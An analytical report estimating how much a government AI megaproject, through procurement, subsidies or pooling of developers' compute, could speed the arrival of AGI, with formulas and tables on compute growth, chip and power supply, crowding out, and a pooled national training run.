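# Government megaprojects and state mobilization as accelerants of AGI

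## What a state push for AGI means and how a speed-up is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are among the companies trying to build it. These companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models of their time. They fund the work mostly with investors' money and their own revenue. A government could add to their efforts through state mobilization, which is the deliberate use of its money, property, purchases or legal powers to speed an industry toward a national goal. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. The question is whether a similar effort could bring AGI sooner, and by how much.

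In the United States, the idea entered official debate on November 19, 2024, with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members voted for the report as a whole. They asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked for a "DX rating" for the goods that AI developers need, a legal priority that makes suppliers fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation contains no dollar amount. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and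 that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

The Commission's definition of AGI is stricter than the one above and slightly inconsistent. The first half requires systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, while the second requires systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second target is much further off, so any estimate of a speed-up depends on which target the estimator uses.

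Officials soon took up the name. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark in arguing that nuclear comparisons misguide AI policy.

The name also serves as a measure of size. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, and the space agency NASA cost about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo moon program. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) converts these shares into roughly $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. The larger figure covers everything NASA did. For Apollo alone, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a peak of 0.4%, the same as for the bomb. It also records that Apollo took $3.0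 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency nearer 0.6%, so 0.8% is probably a generous round figure. Both amounts are smaller than what companies worldwide now spend on AI chips and data centers.

### What a state could add to

Progress in AI depends on computing capacity (compute), on researchers and their algorithms, and on electricity to run the chips. Developers use compute to train new models, to run experiments on how to train the next ones, and to serve customers. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

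AI chips differ in computing capacity, so analysts count them in H100 equivalents. One equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Training Grok 4 would take almost five months on a hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five best-equipped frontier developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

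Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, but a government may not be able to obtain them just by hiring researchers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains it studies appear only at large scale. Developers at the compute frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones gained far less. If this is right, researchers without large machines would add little at the frontier. The largest AI sites also need close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

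A government has six ways of adding to these inputs:

- It can fund research, through grants and salaries for people who work on algorithms, chips or models.
- It can own computers, usually in public laboratories, and decide who uses them.
- It can underwrite private building, taking on part of the risk so that lenders and companies go ahead.
- It can buy as a customer, with contracts large and long enough to justify new capacity.
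- It can compel by law, for instance by ordering suppliers to serve one project first.
- It can pool the developers, putting the computing capacity of several companies under one direction for one project.

The Commission asked for government purchasing and compulsion. Berg and Ho use "AI Manhattan Project" to mean something more drastic, a project that the government starts, that pools private AI resources, and that raises investment in compute to the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. The phrase therefore covers two very different proposals, a procurement program and something close to a merger. They differ because pooling can multiply the compute behind a single training run without adding any chips to the world's stock.

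### The time gain

The time gain is how much earlier a given level of compute or capability arrives than it would have without the state's action. For compute, two numbers are enough to work it out. Suppose that available compute stands at C today and grows g-fold each year, so that after t years it is C × gᵗ. It reaches some target X after ln(X/C) / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Now let the state multiply compute by k at the outset, with growth continuing at the old rate. The target arrives after ln(X/kC) / ln g years. Subtract one from the other and both X and C drop out:

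time gain = ln k / ln g years

If the state doubles compute (k = 2) while compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), it gains half a year. A second doubling adds another half-year. Even a large increase in compute therefore gains relatively little time, and it gains less the faster the industry is already growing.

The right growth rate to use is not obvious. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year. The world's installed stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the time gain in months for each rate.

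| What grows | Growth per year (g) | 10% more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 30 |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 25 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024–2025 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 17 |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because developers have lengthened training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and estimates that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. Growth could then slow unless developers use more chips for each run. Their budgets show little sign of slowing yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic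 and threefold for OpenAI. If growth in training compute does slow, a given k will save more time, which would make a government push more valuable.

### Why a compute gain is not a date for AGI

The formula gives the date when a given amount of compute will be available. Turning that into a date for AGI requires a theory of how compute becomes capability, and the available theories conflict.

The most favorable model for a state push comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need only compute. Time horizon then grows in proportion to the growth of compute, and a lasting k-fold increase in all research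 compute would bring each capability forward by the full ln k / ln g, after some months in which algorithms catch up. They tested one part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two AI model families whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. The fit was good, though they do not consider it decisive. The result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers are not a bottleneck. If progress also depends on the number of researchers, extra compute alone would bring capabilities forward by less.

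Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes diminishing returns, so that at any given level of capability, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. In the model, compute grows fourfold a year, and 18 months pass between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A fourfold jump in compute at the start equals a year of growth, but it shortens the 18 months by only about seven, to roughly 11. Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, but they show that a jump in compute can bring capability forward by much less time than it brings compute forward.

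Changing the schedule for only one use of compute can shift the arrival of AGI by much less time. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks while its smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher). A lasting cut across all research could have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of runaway, self-sustaining AI research by about a year. Both estimates concern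 slowdowns, and speeding up may not have an equal and opposite effect. Still, starting a training run six weeks early does not mean that AGI will arrive six weeks early.

The formula also assumes one jump, after which growth returns to its old rate. If the state instead raises the yearly growth factor from g to h, a target T years away arrives T × (1 − ln g / ln h) years sooner. Going from fourfold to fivefold growth shortens the wait by about 14%, or eight months for a target five years away and nearly seventeen months for one ten years away. A one-time doubling saves six months in both cases. Whitfill and colleagues show the same effect in reverse. When they feed OpenAI's own spending projections into their model, with growth slowing from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

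A machine of fixed size does worse than either. If a government computer equals all the other compute available on the day it opens, k is 2 that day. A year later everyone else's compute has grown fourfold, so the machine adds only a quarter to it, and the gain has fallen to two months. After two years the gain is about two weeks. A state that wants a lasting advantage has to keep buying at the industry's pace, or raise that pace by expanding the supply of chips and power.

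### From announcement to operation

Governments usually announce computing programs years before any chip runs. After a minister or president announces a program, a legislature appropriates the money, an agency spends it, and then the machines start operating. The federal tables of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics list proposed, preliminary and actual amounts for research in separate columns, but even the "actual" column records budget authority, which is permission to commit money, rather than cash paid out. Privately bought chips also take time to install. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

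Only machines in operation count toward k, so construction delays reduce a program's effect, especially when compute elsewhere is growing fast. A program that would double today's compute but takes two years to build would add about 6%, because compute elsewhere would have grown sixteenfold by then. A fixed budget would do somewhat better because chips bought later provide more computing power per dollar. At the 49% yearly improvement in *Trends in AI*, it would add about 14%, a speed-up of a little over a month.

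Public spending is a poor guide to the effect of some measures. A loan guarantee, which is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, may cost the treasury nothing and still get a data center built. A legal order requiring a supplier to serve one customer first costs little and builds nothing by itself.

Additionality is the part of a publicly supported activity that would not have happened without the support, and only that part counts toward k. Suppose a government pays for data centers equal to half of existing compute. If nobody would have built them otherwise, k is 1.5 and the gain, at fourfold growth, is three and a half months. If companies would have built 60% of them anyway, k is 1.2 and the gain is about seven weeks. If the chips were already sold out, the government may only be taking another buyer's place in the queue, in which case total compute would not rise.

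This problem affects Berg and Ho's own figures. Their Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year is about what American companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware if the trend continued, so much of the acceleration in their scenario must come from concentrating the chips in one project. They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute four to five times, for a speed-up of about a year. The formula gives a similar result at recent growth rates. The problem is harder to see in a program of ordinary grants or guarantees, because the companies best placed to win support are often the ones that were about to build anyway.

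## What extra public money buys when chips, power and researchers are scarce

A public program can bring AGI sooner only by adding chips and data centers that would not otherwise exist. How many it adds depends on the size of its budget relative to what companies already spend, and on how much suppliers can increase production when demand rises.

### Public budgets beside private spending

Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centers on a vast scale, do most of the building. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the capital spending of five of them at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds SpaceX and finds the six spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, three times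 the rate at the start of 2025. The research firm TrendForce leaves out SpaceX and adds four Chinese companies. In October it forecast spending of $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The table sets possible public budgets beside TrendForce's totals, using the 2025 economy for the GDP shares.

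| Public budget | Per year | Share of US GDP | Against private spending in 2026 | Against private spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of 2026 private spending | $96 billion | 0.3% | 10% | 6% |
| Manhattan Project share | $122 billion | 0.4% | 13% | 8% |
| Apollo-era NASA share | $244 billion | 0.8% | 25% | 16% |
| A third of 2026 private spending | $319 billion | 1.0% | 33% | 21% |
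| All of 2026 private spending | $957 billion | 3.1% | 100% | 64% |

A Manhattan-sized budget is more than a tenth of private spending, and an Apollo-sized one is still less than a third. To match the companies, a government would need about four times the Apollo share, and would have to raise its budget by roughly 60% the next year to keep up.

The same budgets look much larger against spending inside the United States. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centers, hardware and networking took about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. By that estimate, a program with Apollo's share of GDP would match the entire American buildout. She counts spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, then adds data center construction and networking. Klein's broader measure, which includes telecoms equipment,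 had reached 2.5% of GDP by the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. That increase of 1.2 points is only one and a half times Apollo's share. Apricitas gets 3.5% by including software, but Klein finds that software spending has stayed on its old trend, so little of it belongs to the AI boom.

How large a federal program is relative to the market depends on the input. Chipmakers sell to the whole world, so a public order for chips competes with the full trillion dollars of worldwide spending. Markets for electricians and grid connections are local, so a federal program would be a very big customer in them.

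A Manhattan-sized budget would also be large compared with any single developer's spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That budget would be three times as large, but Anthropic would match it in about ten months if its spending kept growing fourfold each year.

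A lack of money does not yet seem to limit the companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits from the chips involved, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the part without it pays 8.5%. Lenders without the support are also last in line for repayment, so the support explains only some of the gap. A government guarantee could have provided the same support, but Broadcom had already provided it. Van Nieuwerburgh is more worried, because he expects hyperscalers' investment to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, which leaves the boom dependent on outside lenders. If those lenders pulled back, public money would add much more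 than it does now.

### Chips and memory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, for almost every leading AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the die. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, and chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these three steps.

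In 2025, memory and packaging limited the production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, with most of the rest going into other products such as phones. A government that used a priority rating to move logic production from phones to AI would therefore have gained little that year, because nobody could have packaged the extra dies or supplied their memory.

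Packaging capacity has since grown nearly fivefold, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. But even with capacity in place, chips take months to produce. TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

Memory has been slower to catch up. It was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and AI demand also raised memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 while shipments rise by almost 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Part of the increase is because the new racks do more work, but TrendForce attributes part of it to shortages, above all of memory.

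Together, these steps determine how fast the computing power of chips sold grows. It now grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers.

Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it produces for Google, rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. This is weak evidence that overall chip supply is flexible, because a single designer can grow by taking a larger share of TSMC's packaging lines, which leaves less for everyone else. Total output rises only when TSMC and the memory makers expand.

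### Power

Power equipment is a small part of a data center's cost, but it can delay the rest of the project. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. About $5.6 billion of that goes to computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the building and only $0.4 billion to additional power infrastructure. A developer would pay double for that last 5% if it got the other 95% running a year sooner. The wait persists presumably because several developers have already made such offers.

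xAI built its first Colossus data center in about four months. Berg and Ho cite an estimate of around five years for a power plant larger than three gigawatts. The equipment queues are also long, though the available figures are from 2025 or earlier. GE Vernova, one of the three large makers of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, and planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. A new customer would thus stand behind some four years of output. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to the start of operation.

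Berg and Ho argue that none of this would stop a single national project. They calculate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts in 2027, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies had recently scheduled for that year. The government could direct the new plants to one site, or requisition power from existing plants nearby. This seems right for one site. But as they acknowledge, much of the new capacity was already meant for data centers, so the state would be moving power from one set of AI chips to another. The queue for turbines would be no shorter, and it would still limit the total amount of compute.

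### How much of a public order is new supply

When supply is tight, a new buyer bids up the price. The higher price leads suppliers to make more and some private buyers to buy less. Economists call the drop in private buying crowding out, and a short calculation separates it from the increase in supply.

Let e be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Let d be the size of the private demand elasticity, the percentage by which private purchases fall for the same price rise. The state now places orders equal to a share s of the market, and the price rises by a proportion p until supply and demand meet again. Output has then grown by e × p. Total demand has grown by s, less the d × p that private buyers have given up. Setting the two equal gives

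e × p = s − d × p, so p = s / (e + d)

and therefore

rise in quantity = e × p = s × e / (e + d)

The fraction e / (e + d) is the additionality of the order. The table assumes d = 1 and s = 0.3, which at 2026 spending is about $290 billion a year, somewhat more than the Apollo-sized budget. The last column converts the extra output into a time gain using g = 2.5.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Price rise | Private purchases lost, as a share of the market | Extra output | Time gain |
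|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | none | none |
| 0.3 | 23% | 23% | 7% | about 4 weeks |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | about 8 weeks |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 20% | about 10 weeks |

These elasticities are illustrative, and the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. Solving the example exactly raises the extra output by about one percentage point. For the smaller budgets in the first table, the same method gives a gain of roughly two to five weeks for the Manhattan share and three to nine for the Apollo share, as e goes from 0.3 to 2. Like the gain from a government computer of fixed size, this gain fades as the market grows unless the state keeps buying the same share.

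Over a few months, the real market probably lies near the top of the table. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Over two or three years supply is more flexible, as the growth of packaging shows, and Klein reports that investment further up the supply chain is now rising in response to the shortages. The same budget would therefore buy more if suppliers knew about it years in advance.

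If developers are so intent on winning that they hardly cut back as prices rise, d is small and the state displaces less. With d and e both at 0.3, output rises by 15% instead of 7%. But the price also rises by 50%, and companies that already spend more than their operations bring in may not be able to pay it.

Berg and Ho note that their estimate leaves out these price effects. For an American program, most of the crowding out would happen at home. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If e = 0.3 and d = 1, then 77 of every 100 chips the government bought would come out of other buyers' orders. If those orders were distributed like past purchases, about 55 of those 77 chips would otherwise have run in American data centers.

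### Researchers, and whether compute can replace them

The supply of people who can lead frontier AI research is probably less elastic than the supply of chips, because training them takes years. In 2025, Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages as it tried to catch up with its rivals. The offers moved researchers between employers far more than they increased the number of researchers. A government project would compete for the same people, and the economist Austan Goolsbee found decades ago that much federal research money goes to higher pay for scientists.

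How much this matters depends on whether compute can stand in for people. Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is well above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of researchers by running more experiments. When σ is near zero, each researcher can use only so much compute and the rest sits idle. The usual formula combines compute K and researchers L into research output R:

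R = (a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the weight on compute. The table shows how research output changes when compute rises and the number of researchers stays the same, with a set at one half.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times the output | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
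| 2.6 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |

For a doubling, the answer hardly depends on σ unless σ is very low. For a tenfold increase it matters a great deal.

The best-known estimate of σ depends heavily on what counts as an experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its baseline model gives σ of about 2.6 (the bottom row of the table), which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. Its second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and gives σ of about zero (the top row). Data from four companies are not enough to determine which model is right.

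Other evidence somewhat favors the second model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, which suggests that small experiments are a poor replacement for big ones. Berg and Ho add that developers work up to a much larger model through a series of trial runs, which take time however many chips are available. They suggest that this helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. By contrast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecasting model leaves out researchers and assumes that compute alone drives progress. That assumption may become more accurate as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips would then supply research labor too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, which would fit such an effect, but Bogaart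 and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

If σ is high, a state can buy chips and leave researchers where they are. If σ is low, a new public laboratory has to hire people away from companies, so it speeds up its own work by slowing theirs. Giving the chips to existing teams would avoid that slowdown, but those teams would benefit less from them than if σ were high.

### Supply that companies are reluctant to build

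The case for public money is stronger further up the supply chain, in chip plants, memory plants and power stations. These take years to build and decades to pay off, and nobody knows what AI demand will be in 2035.

Developers already face a shorter-term version of this problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how they must often buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and buying too much cuts into their margins. Their risk ends fairly soon, though. Epoch AI finds that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about four years after its release. Anthropic's lease on the chips in its $35 billion deal runs for five years, and the first lease on one of the data centers runs for ten. A power plant built to serve that data center could run for another 20 or 30 years, and its owner bears the risk that no one will pay a good price for the power.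 According to EconoTimes, some suppliers now ask for payment in advance, which suggests that they want someone else to bear that risk.

A government could persuade a company to build by covering some of its losses if demand collapses. In an invented example, a memory plant costs $10 billion. It will earn $16 billion if AI demand holds up and $2 billion if demand collapses, and its owner thinks the two equally likely. Expected earnings are $9 billion, less than the plant costs, so the owner does not build. If the state promises to top up earnings to $6 billion in a collapse, expected earnings rise to $11 billion and the owner builds. The promise's expected cost to the state is $2 billion, a fifth of the cost of the plant. An offtake agreement or a loan guarantee works in much the same way. The state pays only if demand collapses, which is when a finance ministry would least want the expense.

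The formula for crowding out also shows when extra supply does more than extra demand. Suppose the state causes new capacity equal to a share z of the market. The price falls, some private suppliers cut back, and by the same steps as before

rise in quantity = z × d / (e + d)

With z = 0.3, d = 1 and e = 0.3, new capacity raises output by 23% and saves about 12 weeks, compared with four weeks from buying chips on the same scale. With e = 2, new capacity saves only about five weeks, because suppliers would have expanded anyway, while buying chips saves ten. These figures don't measure value per dollar, since the two programs would not cost the same. They do suggest that the state should add capacity where private supply is least responsive, which in 2026 appears to mean memory and power.

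New capacity also has to arrive before AGI does. If construction of a three-gigawatt power plant starts now and takes five years, the plant will open near the end of 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American developers will have completed 183 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2032, so the plant would power less than 2% of them. A program would need dozens of such plants to make a significant difference, and they would open too late if AGI arrives before 2030.

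## Calculations of one pooled national training run

Chip plants and power stations take years to build, but a government could concentrate existing chips much sooner. In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated what one American project could train if it had a budget the size of the Apollo program's or controlled most of the country's AI compute. They concluded that it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. They assumed money and political support and mainly examined whether physical limits would stop the project.

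### Two routes to the same number

The first route starts from the budget.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for one year | | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much as the year before | × 3.99 (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Computing power per dollar | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
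| 100 days of training | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Share of peak speed achieved (utilization) | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Arithmetic on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The arithmetic is right, but half of the result comes from the last row, which appears only in a footnote and assumes training on 8-bit numbers. Chips process these twice as fast, with some loss of precision, and not every developer trains that way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports only one 8-bit model among those it examined from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. But chips have improved faster than the calculation assumes. With the 49% yearly gain per dollar that Epoch AI now reports, the total rises to 1.4 × 10²⁹.

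The dates are a bigger problem, because three years of purchases starting in July 2025 would end in mid-2028. A 100-day run that finishes by the end of 2027 has to start no later than September, and if chips take a quarter to install, the project could use only those bought by mid-2027. Those two years of purchases would give about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The second route needs no public budget. Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies to estimate that the United States will have about 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They put a 100-day run on all of these chips at around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but their own assumptions give less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts H100 equivalents by peak 8-bit operations, of which one H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ a second. At 40% utilization, 27 million of them would complete 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹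 would require 65% utilization. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is therefore about right for the second route and high for the first.

Whether such a run would be two years early depends on how fast the largest training runs would grow without the project. If they grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, nearly two years after the project's date. At fivefold growth, the rate Epoch AI now reports, they would reach that size in November 2028, reducing the lead to eleven months. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI had earlier judged that a run of this size was likely to be possible by 2030, with power as the first constraint.

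### The power estimate

Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. They started from an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10,200 watts, added 10% for cooling and other overhead, assumed that chips become 40% more energy efficient each year, and multiplied by the utilization of 0.4.

That last step looks like a mistake. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that the training run uses, but a chip waiting for data from memory or other chips still draws much of its power. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and the supply also has to cover the peaks. Without the factor of 0.4, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts, and figures for real hardware support this higher number.

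| Basis | Kilowatts per H100 equivalent | Gigawatts for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| The same without the factor of 0.4 | 0.69 | 18.5 |
| World stock of AI chips, January 2026 | 0.67 | 18 |
| Colossus 2, computing equipment only | 0.84 | 23 |
| OpenAI's data centers, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 29 |

The third row uses an Epoch AI estimate reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips in the last two rows are older than many that a project would use in late 2027, so about 18 gigawatts seems a fair estimate.

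This undoes the argument that one site could hold the whole project. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that Berg and Ho counted on would cover less than half the need. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* will have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computing equipment when it is finished in 2028. Scaling up Berg and Ho's $8 billion estimate for the power plants gives only about $20 billion, so money isn't the obstacle. The power also exists in the country as a whole. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, but the project would have to train across many of them at once.

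### What pooling alone would gain

Berg and Ho's more modest estimate is that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and save about a year. They assume that the largest run keeps its usual share of a developer's compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) allows a check on the earlier calculations by estimating the AI chips that the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025.

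| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Nvidia |
| Total | 6.13 million | |

Together the five developers had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. The multiple could reach five only if all five were the same size. DeepMind's figure is very uncertain, and at the top of its range, 2.5 million, DeepMind would be the largest developer and the multiple would fall to 2.8. A government could raise the multiple to six or seven by taking every AI chip operating in the United States, but that would include chips used by cloud customers and by the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

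The time gain formula turns these multiples into months:

| Pooling multiple | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 14 | 12 |

The middle column matches OpenAI's recent growth and is probably the best guide for now. On that basis, a year is a slight overestimate. The 2.5 column matches the growth in chip sales and the record of the leading AI supercomputers, whose performance doubled every nine months according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

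Both the multiple gained by pooling and the growth rate are likely to change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Pooling two equal developers only doubles the compute of each. But by then their compute could grow no faster than the world's chip supply, so a doubling would take longer without pooling, about nine months if compute grew 2.5 times a year.

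Much of this compute is also already in use. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference, which is running finished models for users. If the other developers divide theirs the same way, a project that left inference alone would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute. Taking the inference chips too would double that to seven times and save another six months if compute grows fourfold a year. But the chips that serve customers bring in the revenue that pays for much of the rest. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity from xAI. A government that cut off customers would have to take over bills like this one, and it would harm the businesses that rely on the models.

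### What had happened by late 2026

American buyers have acquired chips much faster than Berg and Ho projected. With 72% of the world's AI compute, the United States probably had about 14 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, American buyers passed the projected 27 million around August 2026, sixteen months early. The projection assumed hardware costs of about $230 billion a year, and companies have spent far more.

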